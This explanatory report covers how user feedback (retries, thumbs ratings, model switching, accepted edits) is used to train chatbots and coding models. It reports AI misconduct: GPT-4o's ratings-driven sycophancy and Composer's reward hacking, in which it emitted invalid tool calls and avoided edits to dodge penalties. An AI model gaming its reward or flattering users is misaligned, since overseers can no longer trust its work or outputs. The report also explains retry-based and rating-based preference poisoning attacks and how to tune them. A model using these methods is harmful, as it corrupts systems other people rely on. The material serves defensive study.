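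Workers in the study also preferred the chatbot's latest answer to its previous one 70% of the time. The two answers responded to different questions, so the later one may really have been more useful. But a pipeline that always labels the newest answer as preferred could match their choices 70% of the time without measuring quality.

Mouse tracking raises privacy concerns, and Chang and colleagues warn that companies might do it without consent. It also measures only what the user wanted. Someone looking for a harmful answer would presumably read it closely, so mouse data would give a pipeline more evidence for labelling that answer as good.

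### Ninety-nine refusals and one harmful answer

Suppose a user sends a chatbot the same harmful request 100 times. The chatbot refuses 99 times and complies once, and the user keeps the compliant answer. A naive pipeline pairs that answer with each refusal without checking the request, producing 99 preference pairs that all favor compliance.

Ordinary retries produce some wrong labels because users settle for a poor answer when they run out of patience. Here all 99 labels correctly record what the user wanted, but it is a mistake to treat that as a guide to how the chatbot should behave.

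One such session can make up a large part of a dataset. If users retry once in 10% of 10,000 ordinary sessions, those sessions yield 1,000 pairs. Adding the single harmful session brings the total to 1,099, of which it supplies 9%. A model that refuses more reliably makes the imbalance worse, provided the user keeps going until the first success. The average number of refusals before that success is

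(1 − p) / p

where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This gives 99 pairs when p is 1% and 999 when p is 0.1%, though most people would give up long before then.

Users who give up add no evidence that refusal is preferred. If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of compliance, 37% of users who make 100 attempts get only refusals. A pipeline that records pairs only when the user keeps an answer stores nothing from these sessions. The log then contains many pairs in which compliance beats refusal and almost none of the reverse. Radlinski and Joachims faced the same problem with search results, where reversing the whole ranking would have satisfied nearly all of their data. Because nearly all the labels favor compliance, their errors don't partly cancel out as random errors would.

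The effect on a reward model depends on what else is in its training data. Suppose the developer also has 20 pairs in which trained reviewers preferred a refusal to compliance with this kind of request. If the reward model cannot distinguish the two sets, it will fit the overall proportions. Compliance is preferred in 99 of the 119 pairs, so the model will predict that people prefer it 83% of the time. A chatbot tuned for high reward would then learn to comply.

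DPO, which trains the chatbot directly on the pairs, would raise the probability of the single compliant answer that appears in every pair and lower the probability of the 99 different refusals. Refusals tend to open with the same few words, so these small changes would add up at the start of the answer, where safety training has most of its effect. Each pair has less effect on training once the model ranks its two answers in the labeled order, which limits the damage from repetition.

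Even a moderate change would help other attackers. If training raised the odds of compliance tenfold, p would rise from 1% to about 9%. An attacker would then need about 7 attempts for an even chance of success, instead of 69.

### Keeping harmful preferences out of training

The simplest remedy is to check each request with a classifier and discard any session it flags. However, if 1,000 people run the attack and the classifier misses 5% of them, those 50 sessions still supply nearly 5,000 pairs. Checking the answers as well would catch some of these sessions, since a disguised request may still lead to a recognisably harmful answer.

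A filter that is too broad would also remove useful corrections. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program may get a refusal, press retry and receive a good answer. A developer who discards every retry after a refusal would lose this pair, which would teach the model not to refuse harmless requests.

Capping the number of pairs per session limits the damage when the filter fails. With one pair from the harmful session and 20 from the reviewers, the reward model would predict a preference for compliance only 5% of the time. But the remaining pair is still mislabeled, and a hundred capped sessions would bring the prediction back to 83%. The cap therefore gives little protection against people who coordinate false ratings across many accounts. Also capping the number of pairs per account would make such coordination harder.

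Relabelling can correct a pair that marks the wrong answer as preferred. A reviewer, or a model with a written safety policy, reads the request and both answers, then decides which answer the chatbot should have given. For a harmful request, the refusal becomes the preferred answer. The attacker's session then supplies a real example of a failure, which may be more useful for safety training than an invented one. The developer should apply the cap before relabelling, since one mistaken judgement about the compliant answer could otherwise affect all 99 pairs.

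Another approach gives each case a weight based on how likely it was to enter the log:

weight = 1 / (chance that the user gives feedback)

If people give feedback on 20% of factual answers but only 2% of casual replies, each logged factual answer gets a weight of 5 and each logged casual reply a weight of 50. This corrects for selection bias if the estimated feedback rates are right, but errors in low rates produce large errors in the weights.

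Wang and colleagues used simulated feedback to compare this weighting with their own method, which trains two models together. They measured how much of the variation in true preferences each reward model explained. On HelpSteer, a dataset of helpfulness ratings, the reward model explained 12% with no correction, 6% with the simple weighting and 31% with their method. On a dataset of safety ratings, the figures were 55%, 59% and 79%. Their method's advantage shrank when more of the satisfied users gave feedback, because there was less bias to remove.

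Weighting would not solve the problem of the 99 refusals, because the user did prefer the harmful answer and a perfect correction would only recover that preference more accurately. None of the studies discussed here tests capping pairs per session or relabelling under a safety policy, so the case for both rests on the arithmetic above.

### What existing pipelines do

WildFeedback has some protection against unsafe preferences. Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who says, "I prefer your answers to be unfiltered." When they ask a model to write the preferred reply, they add the instruction "The response should be safe." OpenAI's moderation tool also removes some conversations. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is not foolproof and call for better ways to filter such preferences.

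Having GPT-4 write a new reply also helps, because the harmful answer a user eventually obtained does not become the training target. If a user complains about a refusal, GPT-4 may write a more polite one, and the model trained on that pair learns to refuse more politely. But if GPT-4 follows the user's stated preference and ignores the safety instruction, the model still learns to comply.

The new replies in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* have a similar advantage because they come from GPT-4o-mini, which has had safety training. The KTO runs lack this advantage because they reward whatever the user praised. *Naturally Occurring Feedback* also trains on praised replies from LMSYS, where many of them came from jailbreak attempts. Its researchers left offensive conversations out of their manual labelling and note that moderation labels could be used to filter the dataset, but the steps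 they describe for building the training set do not include such a filter.

None of the studies cited here has measured the effect of the 99 refusals on real regeneration logs. The public-log studies examine typed follow-ups and found low refusal rates, so the average effect on ordinary chat data may be small. But a few long sessions can supply many of the preference pairs, and an average over conversations could miss their effect. A company could count the sessions in its own logs where a user discarded several refusals and kept a compliant answer, then train one model with those sessions and one without them. Comparing how often the two models comply with harmful requests over many attempts would measure the effect directly.

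## Ratings, model switching and accepted edits at OpenAI and Cursor

A company with a popular product can release a new version of a model, watch how users react and train on their reactions, so it doesn't need public chat logs. OpenAI has described doing this with ChatGPT, and so has Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Both companies have also described cases where this training went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

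On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT's users. The model had become sycophantic. It told people what they wanted to hear, which included flattering them, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the harm, and the next day it began returning all users to the previous version.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's fullest explanation of why its April update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

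A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 3 points higher. If ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores 0.2 points higher overall (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3). At 30%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model handled memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's account doesn't compare the update with and without the ratings signal. The ratings probably contributed to the flattery, but it isn't clear how much.

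### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

Before the release, OpenAI ran offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, in mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, but no release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while sycophancy can harm people using the product normally.

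OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their behaviour with that of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged this by thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and usage. If people tend to reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained on ratings will flatter more and then score well on ratings in the trial. OpenAI therefore couldn't learn from the trial that ratings were a poor target, although it could confirm that training had worked.

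Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems such as deception or a bad personality block a release, even if the trial with users looked good. It also planned to give expert testers' impressions more weight and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Chai's trial supports that concern, since the label that lengthened conversations the most did the least to bring users back.

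OpenAI still considers ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up may be harder to interpret, since a user can give one for a correct answer or a pleasing one.

### A router that learns from switching

GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August 2025, combined a fast model, a slower reasoning model, and a router that decided which of the two should answer each request. OpenAI said it trained the router continuously on signals that included when users switched models, how often people preferred each response, and measured correctness.

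Switching to another model is a form of resampling, but it is even harder to interpret than an ordinary retry because both the random draw and the model change.

Suppose the fast model and the reasoning model each satisfy users on 70% of requests, and every new draw is independent. Out of 1,000 users who ask the fast model, 300 are dissatisfied and switch. The reasoning model satisfies 210 of them, so the log shows 210 successes for the reasoning model and none for the fast model on those 300 requests. A router trained on this data would learn to prefer the reasoning model, although a second draw from the fast model would also have satisfied 210 users.

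Some requests are too hard for the fast model. To find out which, OpenAI could compare users who switched models with users who regenerated an answer from the same model. This comparison would be imperfect, because people may switch when they suspect that the first model isn't capable enough.

As with retries, users may switch models for reasons unrelated to quality, such as wanting a faster answer or preferring another model's tone. Once a user reached a usage limit, a smaller version of GPT-5 handled further requests, which could also prompt a switch. If someone switches to get past a refusal, a router trained on that choice could learn to send similar requests to whichever model refuses less.

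The GPT-5 launch made switching even harder to interpret. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router failed at first, and OpenAI restored earlier models for paying users. Some users may have switched in those weeks because of the fault or because they were attached to an older model.

The router's choices limit what it can learn. If it sends a request to the fast model and the user accepts a fluent but wrong answer, the log contains no switch and no answer from the reasoning model. Measured correctness can reveal the mistake when there is a definite right answer, as in arithmetic, but it helps less with personal advice.

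OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. These users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default, the fastest and cheapest model in that series. OpenAI had said at launch that it planned to combine the fast and reasoning abilities in a single model.

### Rewards for accepted code

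Cursor's Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explained in September 2025 how the company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. It reported that Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day.

In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

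0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor can choose a different threshold, t, by setting the two rewards to 1 − t and −t. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and the chance to make more suggestions elsewhere in the code.

GitHub's Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter in 2022. It hid a suggestion if a score based on 11 features, such as the programming language, fell below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to stay silent. It used a policy gradient method, which adjusts the model in the direction given by

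average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the model's action)

Accepted suggestions become more likely in similar situations and rejected ones less likely. Showing nothing earns a reward of 0, so in this simple form training doesn't directly change how likely it is. It becomes more common when rejected suggestions lose probability.

The average has to come from the current model's own actions, so the old log goes out of date whenever Cursor updates the model. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and trains again. In September 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

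The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor published only these relative changes, not the acceptance rate itself. If both models had the same number of opportunities to make suggestions, the number of accepted suggestions was almost unchanged (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01).

If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 30 of 79. They would see 21 fewer rejected suggestions, which helps because bad suggestions are distracting. But the result doesn't show that the new model wrote better code.

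### How withholding suggestions raises the acceptance rate

Suppose a model has 100 opportunities to make a suggestion. The programmer would accept half of its suggestions in the 60 easy cases and one in ten in the 40 hard cases. The table compares a model that shows every suggestion with one that shows only those in the easy cases.

| | Shows everything | Hides hard suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 60 |
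| Accepted | 34 | 30 |
| Rejected | 66 | 30 |
| Acceptance rate | 34% | 50% |
| Total reward | 9 | 15 |

The acceptance rate rises from 34% to 50% even though no suggestion has improved and the programmer gets four fewer useful ones. Cursor's example reward also rises.

Whether hiding the hard suggestions helps the programmer depends on how much time the four accepted ones would have saved. Suppose an accepted easy suggestion saves 2 seconds and each rejected suggestion wastes 1. If an accepted hard suggestion saves a minute, showing everything saves 234 seconds in total, compared with 30 seconds when the model hides the hard ones. If an accepted hard suggestion saves only 5 seconds, showing everything saves 14 seconds, so hiding the hard ones is better. Cursor's actual reward may handle this better than the one in the example because it considers the size of a suggestion, though a short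 suggestion can also solve a hard problem.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that a new Copilot model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and produced 20% more characters that programmers accepted and kept. If the second figure is a total over the same amount of work, a model cannot raise it just by withholding suggestions.

Rejections can be ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source project that imitates Cursor's method. Its software records a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a programmer who spends 11 seconds reading a long suggestion is recorded as rejecting it. This rule would tend to penalise suggestions that take longer to check.

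### Retraining Composer every five hours

Cursor extended the method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in March 2026, explains that each cycle collects billions of tokens from sessions and turns users' reactions into rewards. After updating the model, Cursor runs a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse. The whole cycle takes about five hours.

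In a user trial, Composer's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The model also responded 10.3% faster, which could explain some of the drop in complaints.

Jackson and colleagues also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing what its developers wanted. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer began to avoid the negative reward by producing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

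The policy gradient can produce this behavior without the model planning it. Training makes genuine attempts that fail less likely. Broken calls never enter the training data, so nothing makes them less likely, and they gain the probability that the failed attempts lose. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. A question is sometimes the right response to a vague request, but the reward never favoured going ahead with the edit, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward. In the meantime, the proportion of edits that remained in the code could have risen, for the same reason that hiding hard suggestions raises the acceptance rate.

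Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training than in simulated tasks, but also easier to detect, because real users notice when a model fails to do the work. That is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for sycophancy, which many users liked.

Synthetic tasks don't solve the problem either. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 (May 2026) on 25 times as many of them as Composer 2, and said that creating tasks at this scale can also lead to unexpected reward hacking.

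### How a model shapes its own training data

Tab, Composer and the GPT-5 router all influence which examples reach their own training data. For a code-suggestion model, the acceptance rate in the log is

acceptance rate = Σ(s × p) / Σs

where s is the chance that the model shows its suggestion in a given situation, p is the chance that the user accepts it, and the sums run over all situations. Training can raise this rate by increasing p, which means writing better suggestions. It can also raise it by reducing s wherever p is low.

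Reducing s also removes evidence. Suppose the model in the worked example stops showing hard suggestions, so s falls to zero, and a later version becomes good enough that users would accept 40% of them. These suggestions would now be worth showing, but the log can't record the improvement because users never see them.

A company can avoid this by continuing to show a small random share of the suggestions that the model would otherwise hide. If 40% of Tab's 400 million daily requests were hard and Cursor showed suggestions for 1% of those, it would collect 1.6 million examples a day, and the average programmer would see less than one extra suggestion per 200 requests. Policy gradient methods already depend on some randomness in the model's behaviour, but training can reduce that randomness over time.

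User ratings of GPT-4o could have produced a similar loop. A model that flatters more gets more ratings of flattering answers, and users who dislike flattery may leave and stop rating. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and did not report training another model on ratings of its answers.

Fast retraining lets a company correct mistakes quickly, but it also gives mistakes more chances to grow. OpenAI monitored the sycophantic GPT-4o for two days before acting. In two days, Composer could go through nine five-hour cycles, each training the model on users' reactions to the previous version.

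### Cursor's data under SpaceX

SpaceX, which also owns the developer of the Grok models, has since bought Cursor. Cursor announced in August 2026 that the purchase was complete. At the end of November the product became Grok Build, though it kept the software that runs its agents (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

Grok was already being trained on Cursor's data before the purchase was complete. Elon Musk wrote in a May 2026 post, reproduced by Gizmodo, that "a lot of Cursor data" had gone into the supplementary training of a new Grok model, but he did not specify whether this included accepted and rejected edits. In October, The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reported on an internal inquiry that began with a problem Cursor's engineers had found that summer.

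The product now relies more on agents working in parallel, and *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* (Smith, 2026) describes checking their work as the growing bottleneck. If programmers accept more code without reading it closely, accepted edits will become weaker evidence that the code is good.

### What the companies disclose about retries

OpenAI does not mention regenerated answers in the March or August 2026 version of its data-use page. It does not say whether the conversations it trains on include answers that users discarded, or whether it records a retry as a sign of dissatisfaction.

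OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 2026 uses broader terms, listing "the features you use and the actions you take" among the usage data that OpenAI collects. That could easily cover pressing the regenerate button. OpenAI uses personal data to improve its services, among other purposes, but when it discusses training it refers to the content that users provide. The policy therefore could allow OpenAI to store retries, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI trains on them. OpenAI revised the policy in September, and the changes mainly concerned advertising, the Sora video app and its browser, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

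Anthropic keeps rated conversations for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using them. According to its guidance from late 2025, it may train on "the entire related conversation". That phrase could include discarded answers, but it is ambiguous.

Cursor gives users a clearer choice. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customers' data when they turn on Privacy Mode. If they turn it off, Cursor may store and train on their prompts, code and "editor actions". These actions probably include rejecting a suggestion, since Cursor's engineers have described training on rejections, but the overview does not explicitly mention rejected or retried suggestions. According to ConductAtlas, the wording was the same on 9 September 2026, after SpaceX had bought the company.

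ChatGPT users can keep retries out of OpenAI's training data by using temporary chats, or by opting out of training and not rating answers, since a rating can override the opt-out.

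## Poisoning a model by rating its sampled answers

In preference poisoning, an attacker gives misleading feedback so that training on it changes a model in the way they want. Most earlier attacks were designed for attackers who could also write the answers in the training data, but an ordinary chatbot user can only write prompts and rate the answers the model samples.

Hilel and colleagues found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a user can poison a model just by rating its sampled answers. The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then gives a thumbs-up when it picks the false one or a thumbs-down when it picks the true one. The attacker repeats this a few hundred times. If the company trains on these ratings, the model may come to favour the false statement when other people ask about the subject normally.

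This attacker's prompt makes the false statement common, so he needs to sample only about two answers for each one he can reward, whereas a best-of-N attacker may need thousands of samples to find one rare output.

### Why an even chance suits training

Hilel and colleagues list three properties of a good poisoning prompt. It should resemble the question other users will ask, so that the effect carries over. It should make the model give the false answer fairly often. But it should not do so every time, because training would then have little left to change.

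Suppose the model picks the false statement with probability q. Training acts on the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), which rise as the false statement becomes more likely. At the start of training with KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, the gradient pushes the log-odds up by an amount proportional to

- (β / 4) × (1 − q) for an upvote on the false statement
- (β / 4) × q for a downvote on the true statement

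where β is the constant in KTO's loss. Each push shrinks as the rated answer approaches certainty, because a change in the log-odds then hardly alters its probability. The attacker gets to upvote a false statement with probability q and to downvote a true one with probability 1 − q, so the average push per draw is

q × (β / 4)(1 − q) + (1 − q) × (β / 4)q = (β / 2) × q(1 − q)

This is largest when q is 50%. At 1% or 99%, it is about 25 times smaller.

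An attacker who gives only upvotes faces the same trade-off. At q = 1%, each upvote pushes about twice as hard as at q = 50%, but he needs an average of 100 draws, rather than two, to get an answer to upvote.

DPO learns from pairs, so the attacker needs one true and one false answer to the same prompt. The initial push from such a pair is β / 2 for any q. But two draws produce one answer of each kind with probability 2q(1 − q), which is again highest when q is 50%.

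The attack doesn't require the model to choose exactly evenly. In the researchers' tests, a Qwen model gave the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr-7B-beta 68% of the time. Even at 68%, the average push under KTO is 87% of its maximum. These formulas describe only the first step of training, and the attack also depends on whether the change carries over to prompts without the random choice.

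### Results with two statements to choose from

In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter model, usually on 2,000 rated answers. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback, which stood in for honest users. The researchers then showed the model a true and a false statement and recorded which one it assigned a higher probability. They also asked it open-ended questions and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The table shows how often the model favoured or produced the attacker's content.

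| Planted content | Training method | Two options, before | Two options, after | Open-ended, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | KTO | 5% | 51% or 65% | no clear effect |
| Fake financial news | KTO | 34% | 80.7% | no clear effect |
| Insecure code | KTO | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |
| Invented animal | DPO | 5% | 11% | 5% |

For the invented animal, the basic attack reached 51%. Adding an ordinary question about the animal to the attacker's prompt raised this to 65%, probably because the prompt then looked more like what other users would ask. When the researchers wrote the poisoned answers themselves, as an attacker with access to the training data could, it reached 97%.

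A model guessing between two options would score 50%, so the rise from 5% to 51% shows that Zephyr had lost its preference for the true statement, but not that it had gained a general preference for the false one. The 80.7% for fake news headlines, one of which reported the S&P 500 share index falling 9% in a day, is stronger evidence of a new preference, although Zephyr already favoured the false headlines 34% of the time. Hilel and colleagues attribute this high starting figure to small models' tendency to make things up.

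The insecure code switched off the check that a program is connected to the genuine website, which could let someone intercept the program's data. The paper's first version attributes the 53% to 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000, but the revised version attributes it to 200 out of 2,000.

Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed in most of these experiments, so a developer who checked only general ability would probably not notice the attack.

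### Weak results in open-ended answers

Most chatbot users don't ask a model to choose between two statements. When Hilel and colleagues asked the poisoned models open questions about the invented animal or the financial news, the models mostly answered as they had before the poisoning. This held for training sets of up to 5,000 examples, with up to 40% of them poisoned.

In a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the attacker's claims appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. If only upvotes on false statements count and the model makes a false statement 47% of the time, an attacker needs to sample about 10,600 answers to collect 5,000 poisoned examples. Collecting the usual 200 takes about 430 answers, which one person could do by hand in a few days.

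The insecure code carried over much better, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after training with 200 poisoned examples. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to get a model to favour something it already does occasionally than to accept a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The insecure program also differs from the safe one by a single setting, so the model can write almost all of it as usual.

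The researchers call the DPO results comparable to the KTO results, but the numbers are much lower. DPO reached 11% on two-option questions, compared with 51% or 65% under KTO. The paper doesn't make clear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase, but the effect is small either way. After DPO training, the false claim appeared in 5% of open-ended answers.

A separate experiment from October 2026 found a similar gap between preferring an answer and producing it. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained two models with DPO on data in which 10% of the preference pairs favoured a negative remark about AI. The table shows how often each model rated the poisoned answer in a training pair as more probable, and how often it made negative remarks in reply to new prompts about AI.

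| Model | Prefers poisoned answer, before | After | Negative remarks, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% | 98.7% | 1% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% | 99.6% | 1% | 7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains a model to prefer one answer to another, which doesn't necessarily make the preferred answer likely. Suppose a poisoned answer starts with a probability of 10^(−22) and the harmless one with 10^(−20). If training changes these to 10^(−21) and 10^(−23), the poisoned answer becomes 100 times as likely as the harmless one. The model will still almost never write it, because nearly all the probability belongs to other answers.

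Some of the gap may instead be an ordinary failure to generalise, because the experiment took the preference figures from pairs the models had trained on and the negative remarks from new prompts.

The length of an answer may also matter. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested poisoning on 12 models and found that longer target answers were harder to poison. Putting the planted content in the first fifth of a long answer raised the success rate from 13.2% to 45.6% in one test and from 15.4% to 55.6% in another. The effect of length may help explain why Hilel and colleagues got their best results for false facts when the model had to choose between two statements, which doesn't require a long answer.

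The two-option results greatly overstate how often an ordinary user would see a planted fact. But if the model gave the false claim in 5% of open-ended answers, about 50,000 of every million people who asked about the subject would still see it.

### The number or the share of poisoned examples

A popular chatbot collects far more than 2,000 ratings, so the danger depends on whether honest feedback dilutes the attack. A few hundred poisoned examples may be enough for a dataset of any size if only their number matters, but if success depends on their share of the data, the attacker has to supply more as the dataset grows.

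Hilel and colleagues conclude that the number of poisoned examples matters most. In their revised paper, they report that the false news still succeeded 73% of the time when 100 poisoned examples were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones. However, the first version gives the same result for the same mix with 1,000 poisoned examples instead of 100, so the 100 may be a mistake. Dilution also had some effect in the first version, where raising the number of ordinary examples from 2,000 to 10,000 lowered success from 85% to 73% with 1,000 poisoned examples.

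*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters. The researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and included documents that taught them to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 in every size of model, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

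Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. But in both experiments the attacker wrote the poisoned text, and neither experiment trained on preference data.

Theory suggests when the share should matter instead. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who reverses labels in an existing set of preference pairs. In a simplified form of DPO, each reversal changes the gradient by a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the model's current state. The attacker therefore looks for a set of reversals that adds up to the change he needs. Finding the smallest set is hard in general, but it must contain at least

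‖g‖ / (2β)

reversals, where ‖g‖ measures how strongly training on the clean data would pull the model away from the attacker's target. If the clean examples oppose the target, ‖g‖ grows with the dataset, and so does the number of reversals. If they have nothing to do with the target, adding more of them changes ‖g‖ very little.

This may explain part of the disagreement. Almost nobody asks about an invented animal, so ordinary feedback has little effect on what the model says about it. But if one honest rating in 1,000 concerns the Federal Reserve, a million honest ratings include 1,000 about it, which could outweigh 200 poisoned ones. The ordinary examples Hilel and colleagues used were unrelated to the false claims, and Zephyr had already trained on them. Their clean data therefore probably counteracted the attack less than fresh feedback from real users would.

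*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) analysed an attacker who adds new preference pairs instead of reversing old ones. Yang and colleagues say this analysis implies that the number of added pairs must grow in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Nika and colleagues also found that when the attacker wants a large change, DPO tends to stay closer to the starting model than training with a separate reward model does.

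*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also found that the share of poisoned answers mattered, in an experiment with ordinary fine-tuning. A model instructed to love a target, such as Catholicism, wrote short answers to general questions. The researchers removed every visible reference to the target, yet other models trained on the answers still came to favour it. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean answers worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which was also 40% poisoned.

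Clean data can strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that a version of the model instructed to speak German had written for a user named Michael. The trained model never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. The clean lists apparently let the model connect German with the name instead of with the task. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned lists.

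The same effect might hinder the attacker in Hilel and colleagues' study. All the attacker's examples contain an instruction to choose at random, which ordinary feedback lacks. The model might therefore learn from clean examples to give the false answer only when a prompt contains that instruction. This would fit the weak results on open questions, but nobody has tested it on this attack.

The choice of examples can matter as much as their number. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), the attacker selected preference pairs he expected to strongly affect models that read both images and text. In one test, he tried to make the models give misleading answers about whether food was healthy. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, the attack succeeded 97% and 87% of the time on two Qwen models, but only 48.5% on an InternVL model. Hilel and colleagues' attacker has less control, because he can choose his prompts but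 not the exact answers.

### From a laboratory model to a product

Hilel and colleagues trained small open models directly on ratings. They did not attack a production system, where a company may filter feedback, mix it with other data and combine several reward signals. They say they contacted major providers about the problem.

Some companies train on feedback that an attacker could supply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model trained on "Love" reactions to answers from Meta's chatbot. The developers did no major filtering of this data and kept adversarial examples, partly to avoid introducing unexpected biases.

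They also used two other reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so a false claim that collected many Love reactions would not automatically get a high total reward. But neither necessarily checks facts, and a plausible false headline may score well on both.

### Filtering prompts and limiting accounts

Hilel and colleagues tested no defences, so the evidence for them comes from related attacks and from arithmetic.

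A developer could discard ratings when the prompt dictates the answer. When an attacker tries to teach the model a false fact, the answer repeats part of the prompt almost word for word, so a program could detect the repetition by comparing the two. This filter would also remove some honest feedback, for example from people who ask a chatbot to proofread a paragraph or choose between two slogans. An attacker might evade the filter by putting the false claim in an earlier message, so the program would have to check the whole conversation.

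Insecure code would be harder to catch this way because the attacker's prompt only has to name an unsafe setting, and the model writes the rest of the program. The attack also worked best on code, so a developer would need to run a security scanner on the answers themselves.

Limiting the number of ratings each account can contribute forces an attacker to use more accounts. With a limit of five per account, 200 poisoned examples require 40 accounts, and 5,000 require 1,000. The developer could also limit how many ratings support the same unusual claim across all accounts. These limits would reduce the influence of honest users who give a lot of feedback, and an attacker with many accounts could still vary the wording of the claim. None of the studies here has measured how well either limit works against this attack.

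### Checking ratings against independent judges

A reviewer or another model could judge each answer without seeing the user's rating, and the developer could discard upvotes on false claims. The judge should see the claim without the attacker's prompt, because repeating a false sentence may be the correct response to the prompt. If the judge catches 95% of poisoned examples, 10 of 200 would get through, well below the 100 at which the revised paper first reports a significant effect, but so would 250 of 5,000. A judge without access to current news may be unable to tell a false headline from a true one.

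Draganov and colleagues measured how well such checks work against other attacks. A language-model judge and a search for unusual word frequencies each stopped standard poisoning attacks. But none of 11 defences applied to the training data reliably stopped *Phantom Transfer*, even when the judge had a full description of the attack. Hilel and colleagues' poisoned answers state the false claim openly, so they should be easier to catch than answers with no visible trace of the target.

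Another approach limits the effect of any one pair without deciding which labels are false. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) calculates how much reversing each label would change the gradient, then removes or gives less weight to the pairs whose reversal would change it most. The paper proves limits on the remaining damage for the simplified form of DPO and tests both methods on three preference datasets.

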